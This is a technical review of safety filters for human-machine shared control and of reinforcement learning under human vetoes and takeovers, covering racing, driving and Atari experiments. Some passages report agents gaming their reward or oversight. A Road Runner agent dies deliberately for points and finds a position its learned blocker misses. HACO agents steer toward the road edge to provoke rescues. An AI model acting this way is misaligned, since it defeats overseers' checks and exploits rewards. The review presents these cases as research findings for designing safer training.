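Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator, where failure meant leaving the track or touching another car. Their filter describes the car, the track and the nearest opponent with 133 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the safety value after taking action a. Training took more than three weeks.

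The smooth filter looked for a command that was close to the driver's and satisfied Q(s, a) ≥ 0.7 V(s). The last-moment filter used the same network but did nothing until V reached zero. It then replaced the driver's steering, throttle and brake with the safest commands it had learned. Arrows on the screen showed the driver each correction.

Everyone drove for five minutes without a filter, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and another five minutes without a filter. The smooth and last-moment groups had 29 drivers each. The other 25 drivers had no filter but had also been told they might receive assistance.

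The smooth filter nearly eliminated failures, and drivers using it had significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter (30.3 percent of the time against 19.7), but its average change to the driver's inputs was smaller (0.184 against 0.305, with each control on a scale from −1 to 1). Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control and were more satisfied than those with the last-moment filter. Unassisted drivers felt most in control, but the difference between them and the smooth-filter group was not significant. Because the groups were small, the smooth filter may still have somewhat reduced drivers' sense of control.

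Participants who used the last-moment filter also rated it as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its imaginary assistant. This is weak evidence that the filter surprised them, because answers to the two questions about predictability barely agreed. The driving data provide stronger evidence, since the filter caused significantly jerkier motion. Its group also felt less in control than in the first session.

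In the last session, both filter groups drove slower laps than they had with the filter, while the unassisted drivers kept improving. The differences between groups were not significant, but Oh and colleagues see the slowdown as a possible sign of over-reliance.

The learned filter also has no formal guarantee of safety, because the network's estimates can be wrong. When Oh and colleagues searched all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's that the network rated as safe, the commands they found were not safe enough. The version they tested considers only 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the safest one, so it may change the driver's command more than necessary.

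### Minimal intervention by simulating many commands

Broad, Murphey and Argall's software filters commands without computing a safe set. It learns from data how the machine moves, then simulates about 10,000 possible commands at each moment. It discards those that lead to a collision within a fixed time, called the horizon, and executes the remaining command closest to the user's. A graphics processor repeats this 60 to 100 times per second.

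Twenty people tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot and a simulated race car. They could move however they liked, as long as the robot did not fall over and the car stayed on the road. Each person drove each machine ten times with assistance and ten times without, for up to 20 seconds per trial with the robot and 30 with the car. With assistance, they completed significantly more trials safely and lasted longer before failing (p < 0.005 for both measures on both machines). They also preferred the assistance and reported little frustration.

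The assistance mattered more with the robot, which was less familiar to most participants than a car. The average distance between the user's command and the closest safe one fell from 0.46 without assistance to 0.21 with it. For the car, it was 0.05 without assistance and 0.07 with it. Broad and colleagues interpret the robot result as a sign of more competent steering. However, the assistance also kept the robot in states where more commands were safe (50 percent, compared with 28 percent without assistance), so the same steering would have needed less correction. Some participants deliberately steered dangerously to test the assistance but were much more cautious without it.

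The simulation holds each command constant for the whole horizon, so the filter rejects some commands that would be safe if the user changed them in time. For the braking car, a 2-second horizon would trigger the filter just under 40 m from the obstacle, because the car covers 40 m in that time at 20 m/s, but the driver could wait until 25 m to brake. A 1-second horizon would trigger it at only 20 m, when a collision is already inevitable.

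The same researchers tested a cruder rule with 20 people in a simulated lunar lander. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019), a safety controller is designed only to keep the craft upright and away from obstacles, not to reach a goal. Near an obstacle, its command replaces the user's. Elsewhere, the software multiplies the two commands component by component, adds the results, and blocks the user's command if the sum is negative.

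For example, suppose the safety controller's command is 0.8 on the main thruster and −0.2 on the rotational thruster. If the user commands 0 and 1, the products of the matching values add up to −0.2, so the software blocks the command. If the user commands 1 and 1, they add up to 0.6, so the software allows it. This rule can block a harmless command, and it does not compute the smallest correction. Even so, participants succeeded significantly more often with it in environments that included moving obstacles and a narrow passage.

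### Parallel autonomy in cars

Parallel autonomy applies minimal intervention to driving. The person drives while an automated system runs continuously in the background. *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, by Pendelton, Andersen and colleagues, describes a full-scale test vehicle that works this way.

*Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes software that plans a car's motion about 9 seconds ahead. It looks for a trajectory that stays close to the driver's current steering and acceleration, keeps the car on the road, and holds the probability of hitting another vehicle below a chosen limit. Because the driver's future actions are unknown, the plan follows the driver's input closely at first, then increasingly follows the lane. The software also nudges the driver back if the car drifts too far from the lane's centre, which goes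 beyond strict minimal intervention.

The plan must stay outside an ellipse around each other vehicle, and the ellipse grows as predictions become less certain. If uncertainty about a car's position along the road grows by 0.5 m each second, it reaches 2 m after 4 seconds. Sideways uncertainty stops growing at a fixed limit because cars usually stay in their lanes. In one scenario, the driver tries to turn left in front of oncoming traffic, and the software holds the car back.

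Schwarting and colleagues tested the method in simulations that included left turns across traffic, overtaking on busy streets and sharp bends on a race track. The journal article *Safe nonlinear trajectory generation for parallel autonomy with a dynamic vehicle model* adds a model of skidding tyres for a snowy track and tests with several driving styles. It reports that the method avoided collisions with minimal intervention, although the skidding model handles only stationary surroundings.

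The 2017 method assumes that the software knows the positions of the car, the road edges and all other vehicles. *CARPAL* (2020) considers what to do when perception errors make the automated plan unreliable. It counts an intervention as correct if the driver's path would come within 1.6 m of an obstacle and the automated plan would actually do better. Without the second condition, a filter could replace a risky manoeuvre with a worse one.

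### Shields from a formal specification

A shield is a filter that software builds from a requirement, such as "reach the exit without entering an occupied cell". Designers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The software uses a finite model of the system to work out in advance which actions in each state keep the requirement achievable. The shield blocks all other actions while the system runs.

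If the surroundings are partly random, the requirement may set a minimum probability of success. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, meet such requirements by changing how often the system takes each action. They blend the probabilities that the person's and the machine's policies assign to each action:

π(a | s) = (1 − α(s)) πₕ(a | s) + α(s) πₘ(a | s).

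The system then picks one action at random according to these probabilities. Because it doesn't average the actions, it can't combine left and right into a path that hits the pillar between them. The software chooses πₘ so that the combined policy meets the requirement and changes the person's probabilities as little as possible.

For example, a user might choose twice between a risky action, which goes wrong with probability 0.6, and a careful one, which goes wrong with probability 0.4. The user crashes only if both steps go wrong, so someone who picks either action with equal probability crashes with probability 0.5² = 0.25. If the requirement limits the crash probability to 0.21, each step may go wrong with probability at most √0.21 ≈ 0.458. The combined policy can then choose the risky action at most 29 percent of the time.

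With α = 0.5, the machine has to choose the risky action about 8 percent of the time, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29. If α is below about 0.42, even a machine that never chooses the risky action cannot reduce the risk enough. The software then reports that the problem has no solution, and the designer has to give the machine more authority or relax the requirement.

In an experiment by Jansen and colleagues, five people steered a simulated wheelchair across a grid while a robot vacuum cleaner moved around at random. The software learned a model of each person's choices from their commands. The researchers report detailed results for one participant, with a required probability of 0.7 of reaching the exit without a crash. The model of this participant alone achieved a probability of 0.546, the machine alone 0.906, and the combined policy 0.747. In simulation, the combined policy avoided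 a crash in roughly 70 percent of runs.

The guarantee holds only if the person behaves like the model. Someone who tires, or tests the assistance as Broad and colleagues' participants did, may behave differently. The requirement in this experiment allowed failure in up to 30 percent of journeys, so a proof that the system meets it does not make the wheelchair safe enough to use. The calculation also scales poorly. For an 8 × 8 grid with one moving obstacle, which has 2,304 states, it took 14 seconds. A second obstacle raised the number of states to 82,944, and the computer ran out of memory.

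### Filtering a blended command

A filter can also check the result of blending, which may be unsafe even when both original commands are safe. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* places a barrier function after the blend, at the stage that converts the desired hand position into joint angles. The filter therefore protects the whole arm, including the elbow.

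Simulation tests compared the filter with a method that penalizes closeness to obstacles but lets the software trade that penalty against following the desired path. On a path designed to clip the edges of a shelf, the filter averaged 16.8 collisions per run and the penalty method 19.3. With moving obstacles, the filter averaged 2.1 and the penalty method 1.6. The filter made contacts shorter and shallower but did not eliminate them. It approximates the barrier condition in discrete steps, so the arm can briefly cross the boundary between updates, and it ignores the speed of moving obstacles.

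Ten people used a virtual-reality headset to move cubes through clutter. Blending without a barrier filter tended to cause more collisions than direct control. Adding the filter reduced collisions under blending, but direct control with the filter had the fewest. The study was too small to establish these differences, and it found no significant differences in workload. Most participants preferred either blending with the filter or direct control without obstacle avoidance.

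### Wrong models and cautious models

A filter's guarantee covers only the dynamics in its model and the obstacles its sensors detect. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The filter still waits until the obstacle is 25 m away to brake fully, and the car hits it at about 14 m/s. If the road is dry but the sensors detect obstacles only up to 20 m away, the filter has to keep the car below √(16 × 20), or about 17.9 m/s, even when the road is clear.

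If designers assume the worst case, the filter blocks useful actions. For example, a filter that assumes wet-road braking forces a driver at 20 m/s to start slowing 50 m from an obstacle, even on a dry road. Other people's behaviour is harder to bound. Trautman's merging driver gets stuck because the software rates no gap as safe enough. Oh and colleagues faced the same problem in racing, where an opponent can swerve into the driver's car at any time. A filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible, so they trained theirs with ordinary opponents and accepted that it could not rule out collisions. It did not significantly reduce collisions with other cars, and most of the measured safety gain came from keeping drivers on the track. When a person vetoes a learning agent's actions during training, their judgment replaces the model, and it can also be too late or too cautious.

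## How human guidance at run time narrows exploration

During training, a person guards against the program's mistakes, rather than a copilot or filter guarding against the person's. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* why model-free agents need such a guard. These agents do not predict what their actions will lead to and learn only from the rewards they receive. Such an agent avoids a harmful action only after trying it, or a similar one, and receiving a bad reward. A car that learned this way would have to hit pedestrians before it learned not to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that good driving later cannot make up for a crash.

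The agent could make its mistakes in a simulator instead, but Saunders and colleagues argue that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately enough, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. Imitating recorded human behaviour gives the agent a safer start, but even small deviations from that behaviour can be dangerous, and further trial and error can introduce new dangerous behaviour.

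### The behaviour policy

At each step, the learning agent proposes an action from its policy πₙ. The supervisor either allows it or rejects it and takes an action from their own policy πₕ instead. Let I(s, a) be 1 if the supervisor rejects action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The system can execute an action a for two reasons. The agent may propose a and the supervisor may allow it, which has probability πₙ(a | s)(1 − I(s, a)). Or the agent may propose something that the supervisor rejects, and the supervisor may choose a instead. The probability of a rejection is

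G(s) = Σ I(s, a′) πₙ(a′ | s),

where the sum covers all actions a′. Adding the two cases gives the behaviour policy, which Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, use to describe HACO:

π_b(a | s) = πₙ(a | s)(1 − I(s, a)) + πₕ(a | s) G(s).

Suppose a car approaches a parked truck. The supervisor rejects driving straight on and always steers left instead, so G is 0.1.

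| Action | Agent's policy | Supervisor's choice after a rejection | Behaviour policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Steer left | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Drive straight on | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The car never hits the truck during training, but the agent still proposes to drive into it one time in ten, and would do so if the supervisor left now.

A veto without a demonstration fits the same equation. If the agent has to redraw until it proposes an acceptable action, it brakes with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and steers left with probability 0.22. The equation can also describe an unreliable supervisor if I is a probability. If I = 0.95 for driving straight on, the car does so with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

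### Fewer states and fewer sequences

A veto also keeps the agent out of every state that it could have reached only through the rejected action. If the supervisor never lets the car leave the road, the agent never experiences a ditch. Li and colleagues say that guidance at run time can greatly narrow the range of states and actions an agent explores.

An agent with 5 possible actions at each of 10 steps can produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different sequences. If the supervisor vetoes 2 of the 5 at every step, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 remain, about 165 times fewer.

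This is a count of reachable sequences and does not mean the agent learns 165 times faster. Learning algorithms do not try every sequence, and many sequences lead to the same state. Suppose the five actions move a robot up, down, left or right on a grid, or leave it where it is. In ten steps it can reach 221 cells. Without the moves down and left, it can reach 66, only about 3.3 times fewer. The agent may also keep proposing rejected actions, and each proposal uses up a training step.

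Measured gains depend heavily on the task. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure eight, with an automatic filter as the guard. Agents that trained with the filter and always started from safe states reached 80 percent of their final score ten times faster than unguarded agents, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200 out of 250. Each step of the full version of the guarded training took about five times as long because the filter had to compute its corrections. The saving in steps therefore matters most where practice on a real machine is expensive.

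Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained a simulated car on two tasks. The more reliable of their two filters made learning substantially faster when the car had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The gain was smaller when the car had to reach a goal among pillars. They suggest that the shortest path to the goal often avoided the obstacles anyway, whereas driving faster around the circle tended to lead the car into the wall.

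*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment in which one person supervised an agent on a single map in a driving simulator. The agent reached a 90 percent success rate after 15,000 steps, while a method that had no supervisor and penalized collisions took 185,000 steps to do about as well. The supervisor's takeovers also showed the agent what to do, so narrower exploration accounts for only part of the difference.

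### Training a blocker to replace the supervisor

Saunders and colleagues tested human vetoes on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each game as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, a chase game, it must not lose a life on the first level. The agent can avoid each catastrophe at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the games.

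Two of the researchers acted as supervisors. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a supervisor watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent for proposing them. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions, and adjusted it to err toward vetoing too often. The blocker replaced the supervisor, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

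Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked for agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

In Road Runner, the agent can score more by dying at a particular moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker failed to recognize the danger, presumably because this position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

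The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training examples. Retraining on the corrected data cut the average death rate from 20 per 10,000 frames to one, compared with 50 without oversight. A blocker has to recognize dangers that may not appear in the agent's early behaviour, and if the reward favours a catastrophe, the agent's random exploration acts as a search for catastrophic actions the blocker misses.

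Penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes either. Agents in a comparison group received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their actions after the initial human oversight, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger stops encountering it, and further learning can overwrite what the agent knew about it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Its attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its most probable action. The guard therefore has to stay for as long as such an agent keeps learning, even if the agent seems competent.

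### The cost of human attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × examples needed.

A blocker takes longer to train when the agent is safer, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes for it to learn from. In Pong, the blocker needed 120 examples. The supervisor took 0.8 seconds per frame and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 frames. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

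Other games would take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and the researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch it. They conclude that their method would not scale in this form. One remedy they propose is to call the supervisor only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation.

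*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* develops this idea mathematically. Its agent asks a mentor for help in states that differ too much from anything it has experienced. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually becomes self-sufficient. The result relies on a good measure of similarity, because two street scenes can look almost the same even though a child stands behind a parked car in only one.

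*UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the supervisor's job. A second learning program decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, while a person remains available as a backup. Unlike the Atari blocker, this program keeps learning alongside the agent, so it may adapt when the agent's behaviour changes.

### How many failures a guard lets through

Suppose training takes 10,000 steps and the agent proposes a dangerous action in 1 percent of them. Without a guard, one would expect 100 failures. If the supervisor misses 5 percent of the dangerous proposals and always replaces the others with safe actions, the expected number is

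10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

This is a large improvement, but if the misses are independent, the chance of finishing training without a failure is still under 1 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would require the supervisor to miss no more than about one dangerous proposal in 2,000. A person's reaction time alone can make that difficult.

The appendix of the HACO paper gives a general bound. It limits V_b, the expected number of unsafe steps under the behaviour policy, where later steps count for less according to the discount factor γ. For a finite list of actions, the bound rests on two assumptions about every state:

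- When the supervisor acts, the probability that the action is unsafe is at most ε.
- The probabilities that the supervisor would let through each unsafe action add up to at most κ.

The proof then leads to

V_b ≤ [ε + κ + γεK′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

K′ is the supervisor's tolerance, the largest number of actions they allow in any state. The published formula has ε² instead of ε in the last term, but the square does not follow from the preceding line of the proof.

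The difference is large. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, κ = 0.05 and K′ = 3, the published formula gives 5.1 unsafe steps and the corrected one gives 35, out of a possible 100. Fortunately, the same assumptions support a simpler and tighter bound. An unsafe action can get through only if the supervisor misses it, which has a probability of at most κ, or if the supervisor takes over and makes a mistake, which has a probability of at most ε. Adding this up over all discounted steps gives

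V_b ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ),

which is also 5.1 in this example. The bound allows for an agent that proposes nothing but dangerous actions, so a reasonable agent should do much better. Both assumptions must hold in every state, however, including those in which the supervisor is tired or has a poor view.

Peng and colleagues' earlier bound needs only the assumption about ε. Their main experiments use a trained expert policy as the guard, and it rejects any action that it would choose itself with a probability below η. Every action it allows therefore has a probability of at least η under the expert's policy. Since the expert's unsafe actions have a total probability of at most ε, the unsafe actions that get through can add up to at most ε/η. This takes the place of κ:

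V_b ≤ [ε + ε/η + γεK′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

Raising η makes the guard stricter and lowers the bound, but it also leaves the agent less freedom to explore. In the driving simulator, the trained agent's performance fell as η rose above 0.05. At η = 1, the expert did all the driving. Weaker experts, which completed only 60 or 30 percent of their own drives, made training less safe and produced worse agents.

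### Safe regions that stay closed

A supervisor who is too cautious can keep the agent from discovering good behaviour. If the best safe route earns a reward of 10 and the supervisor always vetoes it, more training won't help the agent do better than the next best route, which might earn 8.

The agent can also avoid more than the supervisor intended. In Space Invaders, the agent started on the left. After the supervisor stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes. It never went under the other two barriers, so the supervisor could not collect examples there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for these examples would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

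HACO's agents learned caution from their human supervisors. Li and colleagues report that people usually slow the car to rescue it from a risky situation, and that the trained agents tend to drive slowly and yield often at intersections.

In their work on filtered learning, Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not have this drawback. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. A policy that is always safe never triggers this filter, so it earns the same reward with or without it. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter makes the executed behaviour safe. The best result under the filter is therefore the same as the best safe result. This holds only if training starts in safe states and the filter stays in place afterwards.

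The experiments agree with the theorem. Agents trained with a filter eventually performed at least as well as agents trained without one. One filter used simulation to check whether the car could still stop safely, and it prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. The other used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter.

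A human supervisor will sometimes reject safe actions. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) proposes a guard that intervenes based on estimates of value, without assuming that the teacher is optimal. The agent can then take actions that the teacher would not have taken, if the estimate is favourable. However, these estimates are least reliable in states that neither the teacher nor the agent has visited.

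### Too little experience of danger

An agent that never gets into danger has little data on how to avoid it or get out of it. The data can also be misleading, depending on how the software records a veto. Suppose the agent proposes to drive straight at a truck and the supervisor steers around it. If the software stores the agent's proposal together with the safe outcome, the agent may learn that driving straight at a truck is safe.

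Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested what happens when the guard leaves. They had trained their quadrotor with a penalty for each correction, proportional to the square of its size, and they varied the weight of this penalty. These were the average scores out of 250:

| Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score after removing the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
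| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

Agents trained with a light penalty came to depend on the filter and could barely fly the course without it. Those trained with a heavier penalty flew as well without the filter as with it. Agents at every penalty weight still broke the flight limits once the filter was removed, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The limits cut off the outer edge of the figure eight, so an agent could score well by crossing them.

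Recordings of mistakes and corrections do not necessarily solve the problem. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) compares models trained only on an expert's behaviour with models trained on interactions between an expert and a novice. The interaction data helped models escape heavily penalised states. But when a route could lead through such states, models trained only on expert data generally avoided them, while models trained on interaction data did not. Models may therefore need different data to learn to avoid a danger than to learn to recover from it.

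The simplest solution is to keep the guard after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same automatic filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. If the guard is a person, they must keep supervising indefinitely unless an automatic blocker can reliably take over.

Another option is to let the agent practise recovery. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a pretrained recovery policy takes over when the agent reaches an unsafe state. The agent imitates the recovery actions only if they succeed, because imitating failed ones made it less safe and less capable. The method's advantage in reward was largest where the recovery policy was weak or unguarded training was dangerous, and smallest where unguarded training was safe and recovery was reliable. The method requires someone to provide the recovery policy first, and it was tested only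 on simulated walking robots.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extracts more information from each intervention. When the supervisor corrects an action, the software predicts the states the agent would have reached over the next L steps without the correction. It then trains the agent to prefer the supervisor's correction in those states too, so the agent learns about dangers it never reached.

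This assumes that the same correction would still be right later. If a car is drifting toward the edge of the road, steering slightly left is probably a good correction both now and half a second from now. Five seconds from now, the same correction would be useless because the car would be in the ditch. A larger L covers more dangerous states but makes the labels less accurate, and Cai and colleagues show that L has to balance the two.

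## Training a policy from human takeovers

When a supervisor takes over, they prevent an accident and demonstrate what the agent should have done. Learning methods differ in how much they learn from that demonstration. The simplest alternative, behavioural cloning, copies an expert's recorded actions and doesn't use takeovers.

### Why copying recordings fails

The recordings contain only the situations the expert got into. If a cloned driver drifts toward the edge of the road, it has few examples to copy, because a good driver is rarely there. Its next action is likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

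Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε per step in states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the clone's expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

For example, let T be 100 and ε be 0.001. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per drive on average. If the first mistake made every later step a mistake too, the average would be about 4.9. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure but nearly quadruples the second.

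Li and colleagues recorded an hour of driving, about 36,000 steps, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The human driver reached the destination in 98 percent of drives. A policy cloned from this data reached it in 1 percent.

### DAgger and its human-gated version

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It lets the learner drive and asks the expert what they would have done in the states the learner reaches. In round i, the software executes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's otherwise. Usually β₁ is 1, so the expert does all the driving in the first round, and βᵢ then falls toward 0. The software records the expert's action at every step, even when it executes the learner's. It then trains the next policy on the labels from all rounds so far, giving corrections no extra weight.

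The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learners visited. The factor u is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

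DAgger works well when the expert is a program, but it is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching the effects of their actions. If the learner always has control, the person turns a wheel that does nothing. If control switches at random from step to step, the car seems to respond late, and people may change how they steer. The labels then no longer show how the person would normally drive. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also dangerous.

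In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person takes control when they judge the situation unsafe and decides when to hand it back. The software records labels only during these takeovers and adds them to an initial set of ordinary demonstrations. All labels again count equally in training.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a road where the learner had to weave between parked cars. Every policy started from the same 10,000 demonstrated actions and received up to 2,000 new labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth round β had fallen to 0.44, so the learner controlled more than half the steps, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag spoiled the labels. The evaluation used only eight arrangements of obstacles.

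HG-DAgger also trains several networks and records how much they disagree at each takeover, as a measure of the learner's uncertainty. The average uncertainty over the last quarter of the takeovers gives a threshold above which the finished policy is probably unreliable.

### Giving takeovers more weight

Weighting every step equally becomes a problem when takeovers are rare. In a dataset with 900 ordinary steps and 100 takeover steps, the takeovers make up only a tenth of the training signal, although they show how to escape danger and the ordinary steps mostly show how to drive straight. Counting each takeover step nine times gives the two kinds of steps equal influence.

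Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives takeovers more weight in this way. According to *MILE* (2025), IWR also trains on the agent's own actions from steps where nobody intervened, treating them as acceptable behaviour. *MILE* goes further by modelling how people decide to intervene, so it can learn which actions a person would accept from both takeovers and their absence.

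Li and colleagues tested both older methods, IWR and HG-DAgger, in MetaDrive, with 30,000 steps of demonstrations followed by 20,000 steps of supervised driving. The IWR policy reached its destination in 64 percent of test drives and the HG-DAgger policy in 4 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to IWR's weighting, although they ran each method only once.

Neither method uses the action that the supervisor rejected. They train the agent to steer left at the truck, but not specifically to avoid driving straight on. They also copy one step at a time, without accounting for the fact that a harmless-looking action might lead to a takeover two seconds later.

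### How HACO learns without a reward

HACO uses both the rejected action and the longer-term consequences. It developed from Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), which learns from the environment's reward and also aims to reduce takeovers. HACO drops the reward because it is hard to write a formula that covers overtaking, yielding and everything else a good driver does.

At each step, the software stores the state, the agent's proposal aₙ, whether the supervisor was in control and, if so, the supervisor's action aₕ. It then trains two value functions and the policy.

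The first value function, Q, is a proxy value that stands in for the missing reward. For every step in a takeover, training pushes down

Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ),

which lowers the score of the replaced action and raises the score of the supervisor's. If the agent proposes to drive straight at a truck and the supervisor steers left, steering left ends up with the higher score. The size of the score has no meaning of its own, since only the ranking comes from the person.

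Most steps involve no takeover and therefore no ranking. HACO extends the scores to them with a Bellman equation that has no reward term:

Q(s, a) = γ E[ Q(s′, a′) − ω log πₙ(a′ | s′) ].

Without the second term, this passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the agent can learn to prefer actions that lead toward situations the supervisor liked.

The term −ω log πₙ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its choices. (The paper writes α for ω.) An action with a probability of 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.69ω, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns 4.6ω. Without this bonus, the agent might repeat a narrow set of actions and rarely reach the states with high scores, so those scores could not spread to earlier steps. The supervisor keeps this exploration within safe limits.

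### Charging for takeovers

An agent that only maximised the proxy value Q could raise its score by driving toward the edge of the road and making the supervisor rescue it. Q describes what happens when the agent and the supervisor drive together, including the rescues. When the supervisor steers back from the edge, that action gets a high score, and the Bellman equation passes some of that score to the actions that brought the car there.

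To prevent this, HACO charges the agent for each takeover. The charge depends on the angle θ between the two actions, treated as arrows whose components are steering and acceleration:

C = 1 − cos θ.

Suppose the supervisor steers left at −0.6 and brakes at −0.8. If the agent proposed going straight while accelerating at 0.5, cos θ is −0.8 and the penalty is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If it proposed steering at −0.8 and braking at −0.6, the penalty is only 0.04. The formula ignores strength, so an agent that steers and brakes a tenth as hard as the supervisor gets no penalty, even though it would probably crash. It can learn to brake harder only from the proxy value.

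Because supervisors react late, a fixed charge of 1 per takeover, though simpler, can penalise correct actions. Suppose the agent accelerates toward a traffic cone, then detects the danger and starts to brake on its own just as the supervisor takes control. A fixed charge would penalise the correct braking, whereas the cosine formula gives a charge close to zero because the supervisor is braking too.

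HACO applies the penalty only at the first step of a takeover, when the agent's proposal prompted the supervisor to act. For the rest of the takeover, the supervisor drives and the agent's proposals have no effect on the car.

The second value function, Q_int, adds up the charges the agent can expect from now on:

Q_int(s, a) = C + γ E[ Q_int(s′, a′) ].

This also helps with late takeovers. If the supervisor takes over five steps after a mistake and the agent is still doing the wrong thing, about 95 percent of the charge reaches the original mistake, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. The policy finally learns to choose actions that maximise

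Q(s, a) − ω log πₙ(a | s) − Q_int(s, a).

The software updates all three parts while the person is supervising, so the agent's driving changes during the session.

### What HACO achieved in 2022

Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 MetaDrive road scenes with traffic, cones and warning triangles. During training, the supervisor held a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. They then tested the agent without a supervisor on 50 other scenes. The strongest comparison was with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, which received a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions.

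| | HACO | SAC with reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Safety violations in training | 30.14 | 2,768 |
| Success rate in testing | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Violations per test drive | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The person controlled the car for an average of 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, and training took about 50 minutes. SAC had about 92 times as many violations as HACO, mostly because it trained for longer. Per thousand steps, HACO had about 1.0 violations and SAC 2.8. The total is still a meaningful comparison, because it matters more than the rate to someone training a real car. The finished HACO agent was much less safe than the human driver, who had 0.16 violations per drive.

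Without the penalty for takeovers, the agent drove straight toward the edge of the road, as if the supervisor would always rescue it, and never succeeded in a test. With a fixed penalty instead of the cosine formula, it stayed at the starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, which had penalised correct actions.

When the supervisor intervened less often and drove for longer each time, the success rate was only 0.397. Compared with a few long corrections, many short ones contain more first steps of takeovers, and so more information about which of the agent's own actions were wrong.

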